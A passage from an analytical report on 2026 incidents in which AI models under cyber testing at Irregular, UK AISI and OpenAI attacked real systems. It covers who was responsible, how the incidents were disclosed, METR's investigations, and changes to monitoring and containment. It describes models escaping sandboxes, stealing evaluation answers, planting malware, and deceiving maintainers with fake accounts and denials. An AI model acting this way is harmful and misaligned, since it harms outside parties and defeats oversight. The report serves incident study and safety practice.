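| Control | Who held it | Who else could have checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Irregular, which built the environments | Anthropic, whose models ran in them | The machines had internet access, and neither company knew until late July |
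| Checking the isolation | Both companies | An outside auditor | No check found the open connection |
| The prompt's claim of no internet | Anthropic | Irregular, if it could see the prompt; Nevo says that in one case it could not | Apparently nobody compared the claim with the actual network |
| Scope | Anthropic, which wrote the prompt | Irregular, which knew the intended targets | All four prompts lacked a statement of scope |
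| Fictional names | Irregular's engineers | Anthropic, by looking the name up | Irregular's check missed a real domain; Anthropic reports no check of its own |
| A reachable target and a working way to stop | Irregular for the target, Anthropic for the command that ends a run | Either company, with a trial run | One target shut down during a run, and the command failed in another |
| Live monitoring | Both companies | An outside monitor with details of the test | No monitor stopped any of the seven runs |
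| Transcript review | Both companies | METR or another reviewer, given access | Anthropic generally checked samples; the incidents went unnoticed until July and August |
| The model's training | Anthropic alone | Outside testers could observe the behaviour but not change it | Anthropic's audits before release had not covered this situation |

The entries for Irregular are less well supported than those for Anthropic. Alan Woodward, the computer scientist who criticised Irregular's report, also told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, but withheld the rest to protect the affected organisations.

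Irregular was solely responsible for the network and the names, and Anthropic for the prompt and the training. Anthropic could have caught Irregular's mistakes by testing the connection, and Irregular could have caught Anthropic's by asking to see what the prompt said about the network. But the checks both companies shared were the most likely to be missed, because each could assume the other was doing them.

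Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, supports this reading. The company admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which Irregular controlled. Anthropic had been working hard on its own security since April, when it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort included setting its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, but Anthropic says it missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

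Anthropic could not easily have added live monitoring with the tools it already had. The filters on its released models would have blocked the first three incidents within the first few thousand tokens, but the trigger would have been the description of the task as a hacking exercise, so they would have ended every legitimate test as well. After the incidents, Anthropic built a monitor for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, which caught both reliably in the company's own tests.

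### Contractor, developer or model

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been given false information and had used an open connection rather than breaking out of anything, and that the most recent model had stopped when it identified its target as real.

By the end of August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In September it still listed the configuration error as the first cause in the chain, but wrote that the error had exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour, which its pre-release audits had not found. The reruns had weakened two of its July arguments by showing that the false instructions given to Mythos 5 could not fully excuse how it interpreted the evidence, and that the internal model had stopped by luck.

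Irregular, the contractor, was only partly responsible for the incidents. It failed to isolate the machines, and none of the break-ins would have happened if it had. All four incidents happened in its environments, and other developers' models got out of those environments too. The Next Web blames the contractor, calling the incidents a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four independent model failures. But Irregular did not write the prompt that omitted the scope, and it had no part in training a model that would invent reasons to keep going.

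Anthropic's own errors explain much of what came next, most clearly in the fourth incident. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint had recognised that its task was impossible and tried to quit, and it might have done no harm if Anthropic's command had worked. The prompt matters most for Opus 4.7, whose behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. A sentence ruling out everything except the named machines would probably have helped, though an instruction given at the start might no longer have worked 1,800 actions later, because the reminders wore off quickly in the reruns.

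Mythos 5's behaviour is the hardest to explain by the set-up alone. Anthropic reran the transcript with different models from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in only about 23% of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in all of them. Every model had the same misleading prompt and history, so the difference must come from the models. However, this comparison covers a single turn, and newer models did not always do better. Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the internal model had begun attacking its neighbours.

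Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a test that did not involve Irregular, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. The institute had deliberately opened the internet connection used in the test. Anthropic also reran one of these transcripts. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from a particular point, against 0 to 13% for three other models. Because these results come from a second tester that was not mistaken about the connection, they are good evidence that something about Mythos 5 contributed to the PyPI incident.

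Anthropic says that one of its own training decisions likely helped to make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. It had developed training environments in which a task is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these environments and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the range of variation that Anthropic had seen before. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was some weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them, and now says that removing them was a mistake.

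A later experiment partly supports this. Anthropic took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and continued training it with a broader set of such environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But older models, including Opus 4.7, scored somewhat worse than Mythos 5, and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only 22% of runs in the simulated scenario. So biased reasoning alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse there. Anthropic says it found no single root cause.

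Anthropic's researchers found a possible source for the idea that harm in a simulation does not count. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was fake. In some of these tasks, flaws in the environment had made the intended solution unavailable. The websites really were fake, so the model's reasoning was correct in training and became dangerous only when it encountered a real website. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, which is evidence against the theory that training steadily rewarded it.

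The companies remain responsible despite all this. AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* reports an investigation by Effort, a US publication, which claimed that Anthropic and Irregular "bear all of the responsibility" for the incidents. This is consistent with everything Anthropic found in September, if the claim is about who should answer for the harm. A model cannot be held accountable, and only Anthropic could have trained it differently, so blaming the model's behaviour increases Anthropic's share of the responsibility and reduces Irregular's. How the law would divide liability is a separate question.

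Effort's argument about causes is weaker. According to AzerNEWS, Effort found that the hacking stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems, and took this as a sign that poor security was mainly to blame. But no engineer intervened in the original runs, as far as Anthropic's accounts show. Those runs ended because a model stopped, lost access, ran out of time or used up its budget. If Effort meant the reruns, it described only part of the result. An instruction stopped Opus 4.7, but the scope reminder to Mythos 5 lost more than half its effect within three turns.

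Anthropic's account of its own training deserves some extra credit, because a company that wanted to protect its reputation could have left the blame with its contractor. But Anthropic is still an interested party. It chose which experiments to run and relied on its own models to grade many of the results. It also sells the newer models, so it benefits from the September finding that they behave better.

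### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

In the July post, Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this approach to blameless postmortems, in which engineers look for the conditions that allowed a failure rather than deciding who deserves punishment, partly so that people will speak openly about their mistakes.

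Anthropic committed to making repairs as if it were solely responsible, but it did not say that it was. In the same post, it attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Acting as if the whole failure were its own means that a developer has to check the contractor's work instead of trusting the contractor to fix its share. Anthropic accordingly promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors.

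Anthropic first paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. The evaluations had resumed by 31 August, under practices that Anthropic had asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. In September, it called them requirements for partners.

By default, a test must now run without internet access, and the only outside connection should be to the model. Before the test, the tester should have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision and still without internet access. The tester should also confirm that the task has a solution, since a model whose target is offline will often look for another way to succeed. This responds directly to the internal-model and Opus 4.6 incidents. During a run, a monitor given the permitted scope should watch the model's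 reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

Every prompt must also state the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic asks testers to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and may lead a model that finds the connection to conclude that the internet it has reached is fake.

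Anthropic also changed its own testing. It added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release checks. By November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had a section on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. These tests should catch a repeat of the known failures, though Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

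Under the new practices, Anthropic says that testers' network settings should be verified before every evaluation, but it does not say whether its own staff will verify them. If the contractor checks its own network and Anthropic accepts the result, Anthropic will again depend on a single company to notice an open connection.

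## How the failures were disclosed and investigated

Irregular's open connection came to light after OpenAI disclosed a separate accident, the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 July 2026. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts, where it found three break-ins. Anthropic began notifying Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and was still trying to reach one organisation when it went public on 30 July.

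Irregular disabled the evaluation, reviewed its logs, and soon had similar incidents to report to other clients. It told OpenAI on 29 July, and Meta and Google at around the same time. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face had led within eight days to news of another break-in by an OpenAI model.

The dates below come mostly from the companies. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) gives the exact date of Irregular's report.

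| Date in 2026 | Private notice | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Anthropic to Irregular and the affected organisations | |
| 29 July | Irregular to OpenAI | |
| Late July | Irregular to Meta and Google (exact days unpublished) | |
| 30 July | | Anthropic, on three incidents |
| 4 August | | OpenAI, on its case at Irregular |
| 5 August | | Meta, on its case |
| 14 August | | Irregular, in its own report |
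| 9 September | | Anthropic, on a fourth incident |
| 18 September | | Google, confirming three break-ins |

### How the warning reached the other developers

Anthropic knew that its own tests had been online, but nothing in its accounts suggests that it knew which competitors had used the same environments. Irregular knew because it had run the tests for all of them. It was therefore the natural one to warn the other developers, and it took two days to warn OpenAI.

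Anthropic also named Irregular in its post of 30 July, which gave Irregular's other clients a reason to ask about their own tests. They could have started checking that day even if Irregular had kept quiet or missed a case in its logs. This second channel existed only because Anthropic chose to identify its contractor.

The longest delay came before Anthropic notified Irregular. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on Thursday 23 July, identified the incidents on Friday and notified Irregular on Monday. It does not explain the gap. If Irregular first heard about the problem on Monday, any tests it ran for other developers over the weekend could have run on connected machines. None of the companies has said whether Irregular ran such tests.

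The companies seem to have improvised much of this. Irregular later listed among its lessons that organisations need clearer ways to coordinate and should agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. OpenAI promised clearer processes for reporting and escalating incidents.

Some press accounts are unclear about the sequence of events. Constantin writes that Irregular told four developers in late July about the break-ins, but Anthropic says it notified Irregular. Constantin also dates the incidents to May, which is right for Google's cases, but Anthropic's began in January.

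Constantin makes a more important error about why the connection was open, saying that OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. OpenAI's post mentions only a "misconfiguration". The misunderstanding comes from Anthropic's account, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed it correctly on the day. A misunderstanding implies that both companies contributed, whereas OpenAI places the error in the testing environment and does not mention any contribution of its own.

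StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which draws on CNBC, mixes up two testers. The article is about Irregular, but it includes an incident from UK AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 created false identities to deceive people on a software project. The internet connection in that test was deliberate.

### Why the public heard in stages

Each developer decided when to disclose its incidents. Anthropic published six days after finding its first incidents, and OpenAI published six days after hearing from Irregular. Google confirmed its case to the press about seven weeks after learning of it. It is unknown whether Google would have disclosed the break-ins unprompted.

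Delaying disclosure can be reasonable, because a company needs time to find out what its model did and an affected organisation may need time to change its passwords before strangers start looking for the weakness. Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement. If so, later silence did not leave other organisations exposed to the same tests.

Anthropic's hurried first search missed the January incident, and Anthropic says that haste also limited its first analysis of the models' behaviour. The September assessment was slower, but Anthropic still had to correct it a day after publication. It changed the time that the malicious package had stayed online from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems that its internal model had entered from several to one.

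These errors did little damage because Anthropic corrected them publicly. Publishing an early statement and revising it seems better than publishing a late one, provided the early statement makes clear what the company has not yet established. Waiting also does not guarantee a fuller account. Google's confirmation, for example, did not identify the affected companies or the model.

The staggered announcements also made the failures harder to interpret. Until Irregular's role became clear, readers could reasonably have thought that several developers had independently lost control of their models. After the first three developers had made their announcements, readers had no way of knowing there was a fourth.

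### Whom Irregular answered to

Irregular's clients learned of the failures first, within days. It is less clear when the affected organisations found out. Anthropic notified those in its own cases. OpenAI and Irregular both write that the affected parties in the other cases have been notified, but neither says who notified them, when, or how much they were told. Irregular refers to "required steps" without saying what required them.

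The affected organisations probably depended on the companies to tell them about the incidents. The earliest Anthropic could have told the victim of the January incident was August, about six months later. By 9 September, Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected by its four incidents.

Models from several developers had probably attacked the organisation whose domain matched the fictional company's name. Anthropic could tell the organisation about Claude, but only Irregular could tell it about all the models. A full warning would have revealed one client's accident, perhaps while that client was still deciding what to publish. Irregular has not explained how it handled this, so it is unclear whether the organisation received one complete account, several partial ones, or too little information to know which intrusions to look for.

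The public was the last to be told. Google had not disclosed when Irregular published its report, although Irregular claimed there to have waited for "all relevant customers" to do so. Later in the report, Irregular wrote more cautiously, and accurately, that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish disclosing. Irregular's clients probably expect confidentiality, which is a fair reason not to name Google. But a reader who believed the first statement would have concluded that every affected developer had come forward.

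The August report may have described Google's case without naming it. Its only instance of a model picking up publicly posted credentials resembles what Google confirmed in September and doesn't match Anthropic's or OpenAI's incidents. Meta had given almost no detail to compare.

A week before the report, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. A spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". The spokesperson said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed break-ins. Irregular did not respond when Martin asked whether it was looking for further incidents. None of the four companies then involved answered his questions about possible legal action by affected organisations or contact from the police.

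Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained of "marketing spin" in the report and of ambiguous language that made several compromises sound like one. The Blaze, which relays his criticism from The Record, contrasts Irregular with UK AISI, which published the number of runs in its own failed test (122) and the number in which a model went out of scope (10).

The Blaze also highlights an assurance in Irregular's report that the firm has no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems or a leak of a customer's data. Irregular's customers are the AI developers, not the organisations that lost data, so the statement can be true and still offer those organisations no reassurance.

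Irregular does not appear to have answered Woodward directly. Its general defence is that there was one underlying issue, which it has fixed, and that it will share further findings "where relevant". The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, believes the firm made an error and the models then made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. This is hard to reconcile with Irregular's own report, which found nothing particularly notable in the capabilities or behaviour of any specific model. Lahav could mean that leading models in general have become surprising, but a firm whose business is testing them should have planned for that.

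Others in the field blame Irregular less and current testing practice more. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, compared AI testing to Marie Curie handling radium with her bare hands, and said that nobody yet knows how to contain the models, let alone test them safely. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the non-profit Palisade Research, thinks that firms like Irregular are necessary but need better safeguards. If they are right, other testers could make similar mistakes, which makes a full account from Irregular more valuable.

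Without naming a client, Irregular could have published the number of organisations attacked, the number of runs and the dates of the first and last intrusions. A total might have hinted that an unnamed developer was involved. Irregular may have considered even that a breach of confidence, but this reasoning lets the client least willing to disclose decide how much everyone else can learn.

Irregular's behaviour was fairly ordinary for a supplier, since its clients pay it and may have had contractual rights to the information. StartupCafe reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they were continuing to work with the firm, so its handling of the affair evidently did not drive them away. A developer that outsources a test still has to handle disclosure itself, because a contractor with several clients has reason to stay quiet until they have all spoken, and it has no contract with the affected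 organisations that would require it to tell them sooner.

The published accounts also corroborate each other less than a reader might expect from their number. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation for parts of its statement, and Irregular writes that most of its findings match what it had already shared while working with its clients on their disclosures. Where the accounts agree, they may be repeating the same evidence, which an outside investigator could have checked against the logs.

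### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic each brought in METR, the non-profit evaluator. OpenAI's inquiry concerned the Hugging Face attack, which involved no private contractor, so it did not examine the break-in at Irregular. Its terms still show what a developer may grant an investigator and what it may withhold.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August, after they questioned how it had put the datasets together, and for two more in mid-August, after they reported that the data were incomplete.

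The investigators spent most of their time on site after raising problems with what OpenAI had first provided. OpenAI deserves credit for responding, and METR says the broader data greatly improved the report. But an investigator who had only two days and was not invited back would have had to rely on the weaker evidence or not publish.

As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the developer's models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits on the investigation. It received more than 70,000 messages and files that the AI agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

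OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on the last week of it. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. METR answered seven agreed questions about what the agents had done and why. It did not assess whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, the question an affected organisation would probably ask first.

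OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

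METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The developers that host its investigations do not pay METR, but it needs them to grant access. Irregular has a similar reason to keep its clients content.

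The three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the misconduct. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out deception by that model in some of the analysis. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI had deactivated after the attack.

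This falls well short of what METR thinks a serious incident requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data to trace misbehaviour to its causes. Even so, the published findings include hundreds of agents joining an attack that they recognised as outside their task, which suggests that OpenAI did not use its redaction rights to suppress the worst of what METR found. The limits on scope are a greater concern than the redactions, because a redaction notice cannot describe material that investigators were never allowed to examine.

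### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 30 July that it was talking to METR about an independent review. A month later it was still planning the review, and on 9 September it said the two had signed an agreement. OpenAI had brought METR in eight days after its own disclosure. Anthropic took about six weeks to reach terms, but they are considerably broader than OpenAI's.

The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should help it judge whether the models' behaviour was unusual. It can also talk to Anthropic's employees, who have permission to share confidential information. In July, Anthropic had also mentioned sampling access, which would let METR run the relevant models.

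Anthropic found the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR, before the inquiry had formally started. The discovery is a good argument for outside investigation, because preparing a complete set of records for METR forced Anthropic to notice that its own search had missed some. METR will also examine the January incident, which Anthropic has not yet studied as closely as the others.

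Eight weeks from the September announcement would have ended on 4 November. The next day, METR published a report on the speed at which Anthropic is developing AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published findings from that inquiry by 5 November. There is therefore no independent account yet of what Anthropic and Irregular had agreed about internet access, or of which company misunderstood the other.

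METR's eventual report may not explain why the machines were connected. Anthropic's description of the agreement covers its own transcripts and employees, and does not mention Irregular's staff, network settings or internal messages. METR could learn from Anthropic what the company had asked for and what it thought it was getting, but it would probably also need Irregular's cooperation to explain the connection.

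The inquiry may also focus too much on the models. METR has proposed investigating how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone and which parts of its training encouraged the behaviour. Its proposal also covers the conditions of the incident and the safeguards in place, which could include the contractor's role. But a supplier auditor might be more useful than an expert on AI behaviour for judging how two companies should divide responsibility for a network.

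The November report includes a warning about redactions. METR had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased results and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

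Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to move faster. He also said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions. His argument is reasonable for research methods, but it would be much weaker for the settings of a contractor's test machines, because disclosing those could help other testers avoid the same mistake. Anthropic would still have good reason to conceal who the victims were.

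### One investigator for several developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR as their investigator, which partly repeats the arrangement that failed at Irregular, where several developers relied on one contractor. METR has also carried out pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it has ties to every developer with a known case at Irregular. If METR overlooks a type of problem, or trusts AI agents too much when reading transcripts, the same error could appear in its findings about several companies.

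Irregular's mistake let models into other people's systems, whereas a mistaken METR report would mislead its readers. That is serious but easier to correct, as long as the developer releases enough evidence for someone else to check the report. Anthropic helped by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript, but heavy redaction makes such checks harder. An investigator with inside access to several companies can also recognise a shared defect that each company would think was unique to it, provided the investigator's confidentiality agreements let it use what it has learned.

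METR's record gives some reassurance about its independence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access later in the year, though one example cannot show that a developer would always tolerate criticism.

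METR now holds confidential material from competing companies, which is a more direct parallel with Irregular. A security failure at METR could expose several of those companies at once. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year, including the theft of a key for using public AI models. After investigating with its security consultants, METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

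METR also runs evaluations, so it could have the same kind of accident it is investigating. This gives it relevant experience and some stake in the standards that testers will have to meet afterwards. It says that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it has promised a fuller account. Anthropic's initial scan missed a case, so METR's could have missed one too.

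## The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI: failures without a private contractor

In two other accidents in July 2026, models acted against outsiders who had no part in the test, even though no private contractor was involved. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one of the tests. In the other, OpenAI tested its own models on its own machines. These accidents allow a rough check of whether testers without Irregular's short deadlines and paying clients do better.

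### A government test with the internet switched on

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The institute already used one and had just built the other. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. Virtual machines separated the models from the rest of AISI's systems. The institute had deliberately switched off the developers' classifiers and enabled internet access.

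AISI counted 19 actions that models took against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the agent had mistaken two unconnected software developers for targets because of coincidental matches it found while exploring. It hid malware in what looked like an ordinary bug fix and used a second fake account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. When another user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, then replaced the malware with a new version and claimed to have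 corrected an innocent mistake.

The same agent had considered whether the code-sharing site GitHub was real, and reasoned, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." It apparently then decided that the two developers were part of the exercise anyway. In the PyPI incident at Irregular, Mythos 5 had instead taken the year 2026 as proof that the systems were staged. The model continued attacking in both cases.

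AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it can take little credit for that. A human maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. The better outcome is therefore only weak evidence that its arrangements were safer than Irregular's.

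### What the prompt left out

The prompt listed the networks that the models could attack and several systems that they could not. OpenAI says AISI meant to authorise attacks on the simulated networks only, and no interaction with systems outside them. But AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, which requires interacting with outside systems. The prompt did not specify which interactions were acceptable. A model could use a public website to download software, open an account or deceive a stranger, and it had to infer which of these AISI would allow.

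The institute needed a rule that allowed downloads and forbade all other internet use. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* summarises the gap as a failure to tell the models to avoid the internet. This makes the gap sound easier to fix than it was, because that instruction would have defeated the purpose of opening the connection. The institute says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such rules. This is understandable, since few people would think to tell a human security tester not to invent false identities and deceive volunteers.

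In a number of runs, a mistake in AISI's prompt also led the model to believe, wrongly, that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. A model in that position can give up or break the rules, and several of Anthropic's models had already broken them at Irregular when their targets became unreachable. But the mistake cannot fully explain the model's behavior either, because in some runs the model had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the range.

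Later experiments suggest that better information would not have stopped Mythos 5. *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that AISI gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Researchers repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. When it was wrong about a target, it also erred towards treating the target as simulated. AISI takes this as a sign of bias, presumably because a merely confused model would sometimes err the other way.

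These experiments tested how new information affects a model's behavior, not how instructions do. In Anthropic's reruns of the Irregular incidents, an explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7, and a reminder about scope often stopped Mythos 5. A clear rule about internet use might therefore have prevented some of the 19 actions, though a clearer description of the target probably would not have.

### A credential that passed between developers' models

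One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions involved a GitHub access token, which works like a password. OpenAI says another developer's agent had left the token publicly accessible, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused it while looking for a way into the simulated network. The other agent was almost certainly Mythos 5, since only it and GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside the range.

Mythos 5 seems to have shared credentials on purpose. iTnews reports that in one run it posted its GitHub login publicly so that other agents taking the same test could use it, and later added instructions for working together. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* adds that different agents found and reused the credentials in later runs. OpenAI does not say whether its model found this login or something else Mythos 5 had exposed.

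Some of what GPT-5.6 Sol did was possible only because an Anthropic model had taken part in the same exercise, so that run cannot show how GPT-5.6 Sol would have behaved if AISI had tested it alone. It might have opened its own account if it had found no token, and it did register accounts with other services.

Virtual machines keep a model away from other machines in the tester's own system, but they do not prevent this kind of contact, because any two models with open internet access can reach the same public website. Wiping the machines between runs would not have removed the token either, because it was not on them. AISI had to work with GitHub to clean up what the agents had left behind.

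At Irregular, the open connection exposed each developer's models separately, and they could have attacked the same organisation without encountering each other's work, although Anthropic suspects that Opus 4.7 came across accounts left by another AI instance. At AISI, one developer's run changed the conditions of another's. A developer that shares a tester may therefore have to worry about its competitors' models as well as the tester's mistakes. It would also struggle to discover the problem alone, because only the tester is sure to have both developers' transcripts. OpenAI's could show its model finding a token, and Anthropic's could show a model posting one.

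The sharing also makes the incident rate harder to interpret, because some of AISI's ten runs built on earlier ones, so the ten were not independent failures. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, more than 800 times the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 that Irregular gives for its own incidents, but this gap is weak evidence of which organisation was more careful. Every AISI run had internet access, whereas Irregular's figure covers its "advanced simulations" in general, presumably including many on sealed machines or with weaker models.

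### What the institute changed

AISI had reason to be cautious before the evaluation began on 25 July. On 21 July, it published a post reporting that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the same day. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July. AISI now says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

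After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had made all three and could resume most of its evaluation work that week. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, had helped AISI.

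The first change was to tighten controls on internet access. AISI had said in August that it would build finer controls into its cyber ranges and require staff to justify opening a connection instead of opening one by default. It said all of its other evaluations already had such controls, so the cyber ranges had been the exception, even though they were the tests in which a model was most likely to attack someone.

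The second was real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. The evaluation in July had no such monitoring.

The third was to change how the institute designs its evaluations and their environments. Designers are to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and to limit in advance what it could do in that case. AISI also promised to check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route, which should catch the kind of mistake that made some runs look impossible.

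These commitments are easier to enforce than Irregular's because AISI made the changes a condition of resuming its riskiest tests. Still, AISI itself announced that it had met the condition, and it described the work as only a first phase. It had resumed "most" evaluations, so some were still suspended.

In August the institute was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, and iTnews reported that it had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts. It also planned to have METR review the incident independently, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope.

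Work that AISI did during the pause suggests that some dangerous tests may not need the internet. On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI measured this in simulations, whereas Mythos 5 had attempted the same type of attack on a real project in July. Simulations may miss things that would happen online, such as one model finding another's token, but they can evidently still reveal a model's willingness to go beyond its task.

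### OpenAI's in-house test

OpenAI (2026) traced the Hugging Face break-in to an internal evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can carry out advanced attacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with weakened refusals.

OpenAI had not given the models direct internet access. They could install software packages only through a proxy, a server inside OpenAI's network that fetched packages for them. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy's software to escape the test environment. They then moved through OpenAI's research systems to a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the evaluation.

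At Irregular, by contrast, the connection was open, and loading a public web page from a test machine would have exposed the mistake. The same check at OpenAI would have found nothing wrong. According to OpenAI, the models used a great deal of computing effort to get out, so the isolation hindered them but did not stop them.

OpenAI ran the test in-house but still faced third-party risk, because its containment depended on an outside vendor's proxy software, Artifactory. A developer that stops using contractors will still buy software, rent computers and install other people's packages. It does gain control of how they fit together, and OpenAI could impose stricter settings across its own infrastructure without negotiating with anyone.

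In August, OpenAI said it was creating more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending much more computing power on monitoring its models' reasoning.

### The three arrangements compared

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, warns against conflating a contractor's misconfiguration with an in-house escape. The table lists the two separately and adds AISI's case.

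| | Irregular | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
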